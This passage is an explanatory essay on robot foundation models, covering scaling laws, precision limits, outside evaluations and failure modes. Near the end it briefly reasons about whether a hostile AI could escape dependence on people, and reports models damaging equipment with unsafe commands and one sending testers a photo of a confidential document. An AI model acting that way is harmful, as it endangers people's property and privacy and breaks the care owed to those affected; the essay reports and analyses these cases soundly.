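At 20 commands per second, as on Gato's robot arm, a chunk of 16 commands lasts 0.8 seconds, so the model has 16 times as long to compute as Gato had. But the robot acts on old information. With $L = 0.4$ seconds, the last command in the chunk relies on a camera image that is 1.15 seconds old. The arm can still reach for a box with an image that old, but it may react too late when a glass starts to tip.

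Reasoning models are much too slow even for action chunks. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot had GPT-6 Astra direct a simulated walking robot. A 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulator paused during each call. In five attempts at one obstacle course, the robot never reached the goal.

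Many systems therefore pair a slow planner with a fast controller. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares several ways to divide the work on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. The planner is Astra and the controller is π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence:

| Who decides and who moves | Success |
|---|---|
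| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra reviews the movements that π0.5 proposes, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra alone, with notes it made on recorded demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra reviews proposals and has the notes | 54.2% |

A planner that only gave instructions did not help, because π0.5 was too weak to carry them out. Success rose when Astra could correct or reject a movement before the robot made it. The best setup used almost seven times as many tokens as the reviews without notes.

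The Galbot team also found that a controller helps only if it suits the task. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 26% of attempts alone and 48% with the controller π0.5, which supplied 86% of the steps unchanged. On RoboLab, where most tasks involve using one arm to pick up an object and put it in the right place, Astra succeeded in 98% of attempts alone and 92% with π0.5. The controller had no training data for those tasks and succeeded in only 36% of attempts on its own.

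More time can also improve success in a simulator. With its notes and ten times the usual number of steps, Astra succeeded on 81.9% of RoboDojo attempts, which took more than three hours each on average. On a real humanoid robot, Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating while its surroundings kept changing.

### More hours of data

A scaling law for robots usually has the form

$$E(N) = E_\infty + A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

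Here $N$ is whatever the researchers increase, such as hours of data or the number of weights, and $E$ is an error or a failure rate. The constant $A$ sets the scale, $\alpha$ determines how fast the error falls, and $E_\infty$ is the error that remains however large $N$ becomes. If $E_\infty$ is close to zero, each doubling of $N$ cuts the error by the same fraction, $1 - 2^{-\alpha}$. Robot researchers have increased different things and measured different errors, so laws from different studies aren't directly interchangeable.

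*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports how a robot model's success rate changed with the amount of training data. The model, LingBot-VLA, was trained on between 3,000 and about 20,000 hours of recordings and then tested on 25 tasks with real robots. In the recordings, people steered nine types of two-armed robot by remote control. The success rate rose throughout this range and showed no sign of levelling off, but it was still low. On a larger set of 100 tasks, after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations per task, LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 13.0% for π0.5.

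*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned mostly from recordings made without a robot. People recorded more than 100,000 hours in homes, offices, factories and outdoors, using hand-held grippers with cameras. Another AI model took about two weeks to describe what changed in each short clip. Xiaomi's researchers then used about 10,000 more hours, mostly from robots, to adapt the model to robot arms and to the way people phrase requests.

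They ran their scaling tests on only about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours, to save computation. After the second stage of training, real robots tried four household tasks, such as putting away shoes and packing a bag, in rooms and with objects that were new to the model:

| Gripper recordings in the first stage | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

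The failure rate in the last three rows is close to

$$0.25\left(\frac{N}{20{,}000}\right)^{-0.3}.$$

If this trend continued, 100,000 hours would raise the success rate to about 85%, but reaching 99% would take about 900 million hours. Three data points from four tasks can't support such a long extrapolation, but the calculation shows how much data high reliability requires when $\alpha$ is small and developers rely on more of the same data.

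Larger models also did better. With the same 20,000 hours, success rose from 61% with 2.6 billion weights to 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. Unlike Gato's scaling test, this one used real robots, but it also compared only three model sizes.

Generalist AI, founded in 2024, says it trained its GEN-0 model on a still larger collection, 270,000 hours of data from people or machines handling real objects. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presents a law predicting how the error in the next movement falls as this data grows. A blog summary under the same title (2025) adds the company's finding that models below 7 billion weights eventually stopped learning from new data, while larger ones kept improving. Xiaomi's smallest model had only 2.6 billion weights and still became useful. The two results may be compatible, since a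 small network has less to learn from 20,000 hours than from 270,000.

Generalist claims that GEN-1, released in April 2026, has an average success rate of 99% on tasks where earlier models reached 64%. Such a fall in failures, from 36% to 1%, would matter a great deal to a factory. *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports the company's claims that each result took only one hour of robot data and that the robot worked about three times as fast as current approaches. The company has since claimed that GEN-1.5 can learn from one short demonstration. These are a company's claims about its own product, and Generalist says in *GEN-1* that the model "does not solve all tasks". The results concern simple tasks for which the model had practice data, and they don't contradict the much lower scores on LingBot-VLA's 100 tasks.

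### A network of 552 billion weights

Most robot models are small by the standards of language models. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, tested in November 2026 whether a much larger one would help. They took vision-language models of several sizes, the largest being DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 552 billion weights, and attached the same type of untrained action head to each. They trained only the action head and its connections. The vision-language model, or backbone, stayed frozen, so anything it contributed came from its earlier training. The table gives average success in four simulated benchmarks:

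| Weights in the backbone | LIBERO (tabletop tasks) | LIBERO-PRO (changed scenes or objects) | RoboCasa (unfamiliar kitchens) | DexJoCo (two robot hands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion (Cosmos) | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% | 37.1% |
| 8 billion (Cosmos) | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% | 38.1% |
| 32 billion (Qwen) | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% | 38.1% |
| 552 billion (DeepSeek) | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% | 42.1% |

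Performance barely improves between 8 and 32 billion weights, and then the DeepSeek model does clearly better, so the results don't form a smooth scaling curve. Besides differing in size, the DeepSeek model belongs to another family and receives more tokens per observation, so its advantage might come from better training or more detailed visual input.

The large backbone helped most when demonstrations were scarce. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it scored 87.8% with 10 demonstrations per task, while the small, 2-billion-parameter backbone scored 85.6% with 50. Part of this advantage came from faster learning. With five demonstrations, the small backbone scored 39.4% after the standard amount of training and 69.6% after eight times as much. The large backbone scored about 77% after either amount.

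Yu and colleagues also showed that a large network need not be slow. Their network had 276 times as many weights as the 2-billion-weight model but took only 1.9 times as long per chunk (216 milliseconds instead of 115). The DeepSeek model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, and it generates no text here because the action head reads the network's internal representation once and produces the movements. The system needs four expensive processors instead of one, which is a problem for a household robot but less so for one with a good connection to a data centre.

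The real-robot test was a fiddly one. A robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. With the charger near its usual starting position, the 552-billion model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the 2-billion model in 4. If the two were equally reliable and 13 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the larger model would get at least nine of the successes with probability

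$$\frac{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{4}+\binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{20}{13}} \approx 3\%.$$

So the difference is probably real, although each model had only one training run. A third system did almost as well as the largest, succeeding in 8 of 10 attempts. It used the small backbone of π0.5, which had already been trained on a lot of robot data. With the charger or socket in less familiar positions, the largest model succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts, the π0.5 system in 7 and the 2-billion model in 5. Training on robot data seems to be a fairly good substitute for hundreds of billions of weights, at least on this task.

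### Prediction error and success

The charger test also shows why a falling prediction error can mislead. On recordings left out of training, the average error was 0.0095 for the 2-billion model and 0.0094 for the 552-billion model. From these numbers alone, one would have expected the two robots to do equally well.

Averaging the error over a whole recording gives every moment the same weight, even though a deviation of a few millimetres can decide the attempt near the socket and does no harm on the way there. If lining up the plug took 5% of the recording, and the larger model's error were 20% smaller during that part and identical everywhere else, the average would fall by only 1%, from 0.0095 to 0.0094. All failures with the charger in its usual place happened during insertion.

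A second reason is that the recordings show the robot only where the demonstrator took it. A robot that acts on its own predictions can drift away from those positions, and its error on the recordings doesn't measure how well it recovers. There may also be several good ways to do a task, so a model that picks a different one from the demonstrator can succeed despite a large error.

Prediction error and success rate often improve together. In Xiaomi's tests, more data reduced the error and raised success. Error varied less across the three model sizes than across the amounts of data, yet success rose by 18 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. Xu and colleagues found average error too unreliable a guide and measured success instead. GEN-0's law describes prediction error, so a customer can't use it alone to estimate how often the robot will drop something.

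### The cost of precision

In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu and colleagues used more than 100 training runs in a simulator to study how much more data a robot needs when a task leaves less room for error. In the main task, a robot arm pushes a square peg into a square hole. The researchers varied the clearance between peg and hole from 4 to 10 millimetres and trained networks on different numbers of successful demonstrations.

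At any one clearance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, but tighter holes made the fall slower. According to the fitted curves, twice as many demonstrations cut failures by 39% at 10 millimetres and by only 12% at 4. From these curves the researchers estimated how many demonstrations $N$ a given success rate would take at each clearance $P$, and fitted a second law:

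$$\ln N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n.$$

The number $c$ is the clearance at which the demand for data becomes infinite. For the peg task it is 2.35 millimetres. For a success rate of 50%, the other two numbers are $m = 8.59$ and $n = 7.62$. A clearance of 5 millimetres therefore gives

$$\ln N = \frac{8.59}{5-2.35} + 7.62 \approx 10.86, \qquad N \approx 52{,}000.$$

The same formula gives the other rows:

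| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 6,300 |
| 7 mm | 13,000 |
| 5 mm | 52,000 |
| 4 mm | 370,000 |
| 3 mm | 1.1 billion |

Reducing the clearance from 10 to 5 millimetres requires about eight times as many demonstrations, and reducing it from 4 to 3 millimetres requires about 3,000 times as many.

These numbers are rough. The researchers mention training sets of 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so even the first row is probably an extrapolation. The paper's fits are also inconsistent, since the curve of failures against data at 4 millimetres implies about 47,000 demonstrations for 50% success, not 370,000. No run used a clearance below 4 millimetres, so the last row is an untested prediction of the formula. The experiments do support the conclusion that tighter tolerances require more data and that extra data helps less at those tolerances.

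The limit $c$ depends on the whole system, so engineers can change it. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. It fell to 1.27 millimetres when the demonstrations came from a program that pushed the peg straight in instead of first making two small corrections at the edge of the hole. At a clearance of 5 millimetres, this direct program succeeded only about half the time, compared with 98% for the other, but the researchers kept only the direct program's successes. These were better to copy than demonstrations from the more reliable program, whose pauses and corrections were hard to interpret.

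In another task, where the arm had to roll a ball to a target, a small network hardly improved with more data, and the power law appeared only when the researchers used a larger one. They ran all of these experiments in simulation, with networks that each learned a single task by imitation. Yu and colleagues' charger result suggests that a large pretrained backbone might improve precision too, but they tested only one plug and did not vary the clearance.

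### Where more data could come from

Language models learn from trillions of words that people already wrote for other reasons. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* points out that robot developers have no comparable source of data on how people handle objects. Reading one trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 67 million hours, while Generalist collected half a million hours of data for GEN-1.

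The gap disappears when the data is counted in tokens. Gato's stacking robot produced about 156 tokens per step at 20 steps per second, or 11 million tokens an hour. Half a million hours at that rate would be more than 5 trillion tokens. But consecutive camera images are nearly identical, and a thousand recordings of the same block on the same table add little to the first hundred. Robot data seems to lack variety more than volume. Xiaomi's researchers similarly complain that recordings from remote-controlled robots are expensive and cover a narrow range of tasks and places.

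Hand-held grippers are one way to collect more data, because people can take them anywhere and don't need a robot. Generalist uses wearable pincers that it calls "data hands". Its GEN-0 announcement describes this collection under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". That claim seems premature, since success in Xiaomi's and LingBot-VLA's tests was still rising when the researchers ran out of data or computation.

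Ordinary video of people, which Gato's researchers already hoped to use, would be far cheaper than robot data. But it contains no motor commands, and a human hand has a different shape from a gripper. Some researchers translate first-person recordings of hands into robot movements. Others take a model that can predict the next frames of a video and train it to work out which movements would produce the predicted scene. Such a model learns what tends to happen next in a scene, which Gato was never trained to predict.

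Robots can practice in simulation without limit and without breaking anything, which works well for learning to walk. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* describes about 1,000 generated robot bodies with two, four or six legs. Ai et al. trained a separate expert for each body by trial and error, then trained one network to copy all the experts. The more bodies the network had learned from, the better it controlled new ones, including real robots. Objects that bend, slip or jam are harder to simulate. LingBot-VLA succeeded in 88.6% of attempts on one simulated benchmark and 16.9% on its 100 real tasks. The tasks differ, so simulation explains only part of the gap, but a high simulated score is weak evidence of how well a robot will perform in a real kitchen.

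Practice by trial and error can also go beyond what demonstrations teach. In the Galbot team's comparison, networks trained by trial and error to move an object within a simulated robot hand did better than Astra at the task. On real hardware, repeated attempts wear out the machine. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a robot hand whose fingers stalled during repeated grasps until the hand reached 62 °C, and another robot that overheated in both attempts to collect flowers.

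### Whether text has taught robots to act

Gato's researchers saw little sign that text helped with robot tasks. The best evidence that it can help comes from Astra, a general model that can control a robot without changing its weights. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested it on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without giving it demonstrations. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) cites another evaluation, on RoboDojo, that also found Astra good at understanding tasks but limited in precise control.

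Astra can't have copied all of this from robot demonstrations. In one trial, a two-armed robot had to put a flower into a vase, but the opening was out of view of the camera on the arm holding the flower. Astra moved the free arm until its camera pointed into the vase, then put the flower in. People who steer a robot by remote control rarely do this, because they can see the scene directly.

The transfer has limits. In simulation on RoboDojo, Astra succeeded 9.7% of the time when it had to set joint angles, compared with 15.6% when it chose where the hand should go and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. The researchers also gave it written information about each real robot and, in some cases, about where to grasp an object. Astra had learned from images and code as well as text, and outsiders don't know whether its training included robot recordings. Its results therefore show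 that general training can carry over to simple physical tasks, but not how much of that carryover comes from text.

Yu and colleagues' results with 10 demonstrations and Astra's with none support those who argued for scale in the dispute over Gato, at least for picking things up and putting them in the right place. For tasks that require delicate contact, the critics still seem to be right that closely related practice matters most. Xiaomi's model started from a network trained on web data, but it never completed the shoe task without the gripper recordings. With 20,000 hours of them, it succeeded in 75% of attempts.

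Results on new combinations of familiar skills fall in between. On RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the Xiaomi model succeeded in 80% of attempts at simple tasks it had trained on and 57% at longer ones. On longer tasks that were new to it, it succeeded in 32%. That is low, but the best earlier model in Xiaomi's comparison reached 15%, and π0.5 only 1%.

None of these studies compared networks of several sizes trained with and without text, which is needed to settle the dispute over Gato. ScaleVLA comes closest, but all of its backbones had learned from text. Generalist, by contrast, says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings of physical work. If its figure of 99% is right, a robot may not need much text to become reliable at a simple task.

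## Robot trials on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places

A robot trained to put shoes away may be tested with different shoes, in a different hallway or on a different task. Some of these changes are harder than others, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what was new to the robot. Most of the scaling studies also tested robots on tasks that the developers had chosen, but several evaluations let outsiders choose the tasks.

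### Evaluations by outsiders

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of seven robot models at seven universities, where evaluators chose their own tasks. Each evaluator arranged some objects in front of a robot arm and wrote an instruction. The evaluator then ran two models from the same starting position, without knowing which was which, scored the progress of each and chose the better one. For this first study, the evaluators also ran the other five models in each of the 612 set-ups, for a total of 4,284 runs.

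The usual way to turn such choices into a ranking is to give each model an ability $\theta$ and assume that model A beats model B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

A model whose ability is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of their comparisons. Atreya and colleagues refined the formula to allow for hard and easy tasks. Their ranking matched the average progress in all 4,284 runs more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, although the comparison favours their method because those runs used the same tasks as it did. The formula uses only the difference between two abilities, so the ranking would stay the same if every robot improved by the same amount. It therefore doesn't show how often the best robot succeeds.

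The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest, measures success, but only in simulation. Tests with robots that move around take a lot of time to build and run, as It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out. The 2026 contest had 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven house-sized scenes. The robot has wheels, a torso that bends and two arms with grippers. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every goal condition, and a failed attempt earns partial credit for the share it meets. The time limit is 1.5 times the average time people took when steering the same robot by remote control, which was just under six minutes per task.

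He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, describe the system that came second. In 2,000 attempts on the organisers' private test set, it completed the task 41.2% of the time, and it scored 0.615 out of 1 with partial credit. If its failed attempts earned $q$ on average, then

$$0.412 + 0.588\,q = 0.615,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.35$. The average failure was therefore a job about one third done.

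A year earlier the winner had scored only 0.26 with partial credit, on 50 tasks and with a more generous time limit. The runner-up, *Openpi Comet* (2025), scored 0.25 and completed 22 of the 50 tasks. Progress has been fast, but the tasks were familiar. The organisers supply 200 demonstrations of each one, so a robot mainly has to cope with a new starting arrangement. Even with this mild novelty, the runner-up failed more often than it succeeded.

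General models face a harder version of the problem, because they try the tasks without any practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let GPT-6 Astra choose every movement of a simulated two-armed robot in 42 tabletop tasks, 50 times each. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of 40 published robot models. (With different software, it got the 15.6% on the same benchmark that the comparison of planners and controllers found.) The best of the 40, DM0.5, reached 19.3%, but the two did well at different things:

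| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation (half of the attempts in randomised scenes) | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra lined up blocks correctly in half its attempts, a task none of the robot models ever completed. It failed every attempt to insert tubes into a rack, while the best robot model succeeded 59% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring, and the robot models did not. The ability also seems very recent, since GPT-5.5, with the same software and descriptions, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts.

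In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine language models control a physical two-armed robot. Each model tried each of six tasks 20 times, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and storing objects in a safe. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 48.4%, but this score includes partial credit, and complete successes were relatively rare. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models tested, graded each attempt from video. It gave credit for the furthest stage reached, even if the robot later undid its work.

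The robots were slow. In the fastest setting, Astra needed 1.1 minutes for each completed stage, such as putting one object into the safe, which takes a person a few seconds. Argon needed more than eight minutes. Leet and colleagues calculate that the record score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend can't continue for long because one more doubling would raise the score from 48.4% to 97%.

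In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had language models direct a small wheeled robot with a camera but no arms or hands. The models tried six tasks that together make up a butter delivery, each five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts (40%). Three people who steered the same robot with the same commands averaged 95%, although nobody had told them the tasks or the layout beforehand.

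In one task, the person meant to receive the butter had moved. Every human operator noticed and asked where to go, but no model did. Models also tended to drive away before anyone had confirmed taking the butter, a mistake that people made a third of the time. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, the test shows that a robot can fail at household errands even when it doesn't have to grasp anything.

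### Developers' own trials

In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics tested their own model on real robots. They chose 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings and ran each task 20 times. Their model succeeded in 57.9% of attempts, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. On the public version of the BEHAVIOR tasks, a larger system built around the same model completed 45.4% of 1,000 attempts. Nobody else has confirmed this figure, but self-reported scores in this contest are not always inflated. He and colleagues measured 40.9% for their own system, and the organisers later measured 41.2%.

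Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, came ninth in the contest with a system that used a robot model based on π0.5 for most tasks. For 14 tasks on which that model did poorly, they had GPT-6 Astra practise in the simulator, save notes and then control the robot alone. Astra scored 0.64 with partial credit on those tasks, compared with 0.11 for the robot model. In a layout it had not practised in, Astra succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts. The median attempt took 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars, and the simulation was paused while Astra was thinking.

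According to the website Understanding Robots, Physical Intelligence says partner companies have used its models to scoop dirt on a building site, harvest strawberries, fold laundry and help feed cows. These examples show that the models can do useful work outside a laboratory. Comparing this work with the trials above would require knowing how often the robots failed and how often a worker had to step in.

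### Where attempts go wrong

Many attempts fail at the first grasp. In the trials by Leet and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, and several of the stronger models did so in 32 to 39%. One cause is that distance is hard to judge from a flat image. The tools that Larchenko and colleagues first built for Astra estimated positions from camera pixels and missed objects by centimetres. With distance readings from a depth camera, the largest error fell to about a thousandth of a millimetre, but that camera was simulated and had none of the errors of a real one. Astra also depends on having several views. Zhang and colleagues retested it on eight layouts in which it had picked up the right object, this time with only the right wrist camera, and it succeeded in three.

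The bowls in Leet and colleagues' test had such thin walls that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had closed on a wall or on air. The only reliable way to check the grip was to try lifting the bowl. Stronger models did this, while weaker ones often misread the reading and wasted moves on gripping a bowl they already held. A touch sensor in the fingertips might have detected the grip immediately.

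People pick up things they drop, but robots that learn by imitating the BEHAVIOR demonstrations have little chance to learn this, because the demonstrations contain almost no recoveries. Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many attempts. Training robots to recover can help a great deal. The robot in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* often failed at two steps involving the filter when it made pour-over coffee. Trying again after a failure worked in 14 of 100 cases at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With an added network that had learned to correct the movement, the robot recovered in 94 and 82 cases.

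The effect on whole tasks is much smaller. In the BEHAVIOR tests, the same group's complete correction system raised success from 40.6% to 45.4%, eliminating only about 8% of the failures. Larchenko and colleagues tested a similar system in which one language model monitored the robot and Astra took over when the robot got stuck. They found no gain they could attribute to the interventions. On two tasks that required attaching parts, the robot scored zero with or without help, because after each intervention Astra returned control to a robot model that couldn't do the precise step.

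Long tasks multiply all these errors. They also cause a problem of their own, because the same view can call for different actions. A closed fridge looks the same before and after someone has put the food in. He and colleagues therefore gave their model images from the previous two seconds and a separate estimate of how far the task had progressed. Larchenko and colleagues divide the 100 tasks into 413 stages, or about four per task. If every stage were equally hard and no errors were repaired, a robot that completes 41.2% of tasks would get through each stage with probability

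$$0.412^{1/4.13} \approx 81\%.$$

To complete 95% of tasks, a robot would need to succeed at each stage almost 99% of the time. Real tasks vary a lot, and the longest in the 2025 contest took people 14 minutes on average, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025).

Real robots also sag, overheat and break, and simulated results leave out these failures. Argon's reasoning between movements took so long that it sometimes left an arm stretched out until the motors overheated and the attempt had to stop. Zhang and colleagues gave up on their real-robot tests because Astra repeatedly issued commands for unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

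At the human pace of just under six minutes per task, a robot could attempt about 82 tasks in an eight-hour day. With a success rate of 41.2%, it would fail at about 48 of them. Even at the 99% that Generalist claims for GEN-1 on simple tasks, the chance of a day without any failure would be $0.99^{82}$, or 44%. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* completed 88 of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks at least once in ten attempts, so its main weakness is inconsistency.

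A working day is also harder than 82 separate trials, because a robot in a real kitchen has to work around any mess it made earlier. Larchenko and colleagues restored the simulated home before every attempt so that an open appliance or misplaced furniture would not affect the next one.

### Data, touch or a model of the world

Researchers disagree about the main cause of these failures. Those who believe in scale blame a lack of data and training. Leet and colleagues took their title from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Their results are good evidence for this view, since scores rose quickly with newer general models while the robot, its cameras and its grippers stayed the same. Larchenko and colleagues put most of their 2026 effort into training their model for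 longer. On the 50 tasks from the previous year, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.37 despite the shorter time limit, though they had also fixed bugs and changed the model.

General ability doesn't transfer to every robot task, though. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* found Astra competitive on several robot benchmarks but far behind trained models on another, RoboCasa GR1. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra images and hand positions from one successful attempt, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%. One explanation they suggest is that Astra already understood the tasks and failed because it couldn't move precisely enough. Extra data can improve precision, but in the peg-in-hole experiments described earlier, it helped less as the fit got tighter.

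The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks that more data of the current kind won't give robots skilled hands. Cameras don't record what the many touch sensors in a human hand detect, so a robot that learns from video never gets the touch information a person uses to button a shirt. The thin-walled bowls and Astra's 4% on precision tasks fit this account. But the robot models did much better than Astra at inserting tubes with the same simulated grippers, so practice can make up for at least some of the missing information. People also steered the BEHAVIOR robot through all 100 tasks with its simple grippers, although the organisers may have left out tasks that need better hands.

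A person at the controls offers a way to test Brooks's claim. Let $h$ be the success rate of someone who steers the robot remotely, sees only what its cameras show and feels nothing, and let $m$ be the success rate of the model. The model's failures then split into two parts:

$$1-m = (1-h) + (h-m).$$

If a human operating a robot succeeds at rate $h$ and a model operating it succeeds at rate $m$, then $1-h$ covers the failures that even a human can't prevent with that body, and $h-m$ covers those that a better model could avoid. In Butter-Bench, the best model failed 60% of the time, with 5 percentage points due to the body and 55 due to the model. That robot had no hands, so the result is not evidence against Brooks. The same measurement on tasks with plugs, buttons and zips could provide such evidence, but if skilled operators mostly failed at them, the hardware would be the cause.

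If they succeeded, Brooks could still reply that they know from a lifetime of touching things what a firm grip looks like. Testing that reply would require training two copies of a model on the same demonstrations, one with touch-sensor readings and one without, and increasing the amount of data for both. If the copy without touch caught up, the problem would have been too little data. If it levelled off at a lower success rate, Brooks would be right that the data needs to include touch.

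Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, blames the way the models learn. He thinks a machine needs a learned model of the physical world that lets it predict an action's effects before acting, and that neither predicting text nor copying movements provides one. The BEHAVIOR results give this view some support. The second-placed system started from Cosmos 3, a model that learned to predict future video frames along with movements. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also describes a model that predicts features of the future scene. Both did better than Larchenko and colleagues' system, whose robot model predicts no future images.

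These systems also differ in size and training, so their ranking can't settle the question. He et al. cite a more careful comparison from the Fast-WAM project, in which leaving out training on video prediction hurt performance more than skipping video prediction while the robot was working. Learning to predict therefore seems to help even if the robot doesn't predict the result of each movement before making it. Astra complicates this conclusion because it beat every robot model on Zhang et al.'s list, including one that does predict future scenes, though its undisclosed training may have taught it a lot about physical objects.

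Researchers could decide between LeCun and the believers in scale by training models of equal size on the same recordings, with and without the task of predicting what happens next, and then testing them on objects that roll, spill or bend in unfamiliar ways. Data would be the better explanation if the advantage of prediction shrank as the amount of recordings grew, while the results would favour LeCun's view if it lasted at every amount of data.

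The three explanations may each be right about different tasks. The case for scale is strong for picking up objects and following new instructions, because better models improved the results without any change to the hands. All the robots still do badly at tasks with delicate contact, and the existing trials can't show whether this is because they lack a sense of touch or because they lack practice. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether Astra's failures come from a lack of physical knowledge, poor perception or the way it has to issue commands.

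### Harms that need capable robots, and harms that don't

The lag in robot ability matters most for plans that have to work without people. Leet and colleagues give dangerous chemical and biological agents as a reason to track how well language models control robot arms, since a robot could do laboratory work that no accomplice would agree to. Current robots are far from being able to do this. At the 81% success rate per stage estimated above, a 20-stage procedure would succeed about 1.4% of the time. Someone with plenty of material could keep trying, but an accident such as dropping a glass of pathogens may make another attempt impossible.

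A hostile AI system would face the same obstacle on a larger scale. As long as robots can't repair power lines or mine copper, it would need people to keep its servers running, which is some reason to doubt that it would turn against them. This weakens the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe more than the argument that it could cause harm. The system's dependence protects people only until robots improve, and it doesn't protect them from a system that fails to plan that far ahead.

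The harms that a model can do through text don't depend on better robots, and remote control can make up for a robot's limited ability to act on its own. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations show that a human operator can complete a full set of household tasks with a robot that fails at most of them by itself, so a criminal with a willing operator doesn't need an autonomous robot. An attacker who breaks into an industrial plant doesn't need one either, because the machines there already repeat programmed movements reliably. The robotic laboratory in Boston that carried out GPT-5's experiments is a peaceful example of machines working reliably in a controlled setting, since everything in such a laboratory can have a fixed place.

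Robots can also do harm through clumsiness. During the Butter-Bench tests, a model tried to warn its operators about some stairs, drove closer to take a photo and went over the edge. A fall like that can damage a small wheeled robot, and a heavy one could injure someone standing below. Even a robot with no arms can expose private information through its camera. While the robot's battery ran low, the testers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe what was on a colleague's desk, and it sent them a picture of a laptop displaying a confidential document. The model may not have recognized that the document was confidential.

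### Robot models through a programming interface

Until recently, a company that wanted a capable robot usually had to develop the software itself, adapt a free model or find a partner. Understanding Robots reports that on 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence and Generalist each opened a waiting list for access to their best models through a programming interface. Google has had a similar list for its robot models for more than a year. The customer's robot sends camera images and other sensor readings over the network, and the model returns a list of movements.

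Robot models are harder to sell than language models because a wheel loader and a pair of kitchen arms have different controls, and often only the customer has recordings of the job. Physical Intelligence therefore lets customers upload their data and fine-tunes a model for them on computers it manages. Dream Labs, a newer company, offers a model that needs no such fine-tuning, but only for fixed robots with two arms.

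Access of this kind gives robot abilities to many more companies, including small ones that could never have trained a model. The seller also keeps some control. It can use a waiting list to check who its customers are, and because the images and training data pass through its computers, it could look for signs of misuse and cut someone off. Misuse will probably be harder to spot than with text, because a request for help with a nerve agent contains words that reveal its purpose, while an arm pouring one clear liquid into another looks much the same whatever the liquids are.

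The seller may not keep this control for long, since a moving robot can't wait for a slow network. Sunday Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot, moved its model from the cloud onto the robot because interruptions in customers' Wi-Fi were hurting its performance. Physical Intelligence and Generalist both ask applicants whether they need to run the model locally. Once the weights are on a machine that another company built, that company may be able to copy them, and the seller no longer sees what the robot is doing.

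Some of these abilities are available without a waiting list. Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0.5 in September 2025, so anyone can train that model on new tasks. Most of the language models that Leet and colleagues tested are ordinary commercial products with no special training for their robot. The cheapest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed a stage of a task for an average of 38 cents.
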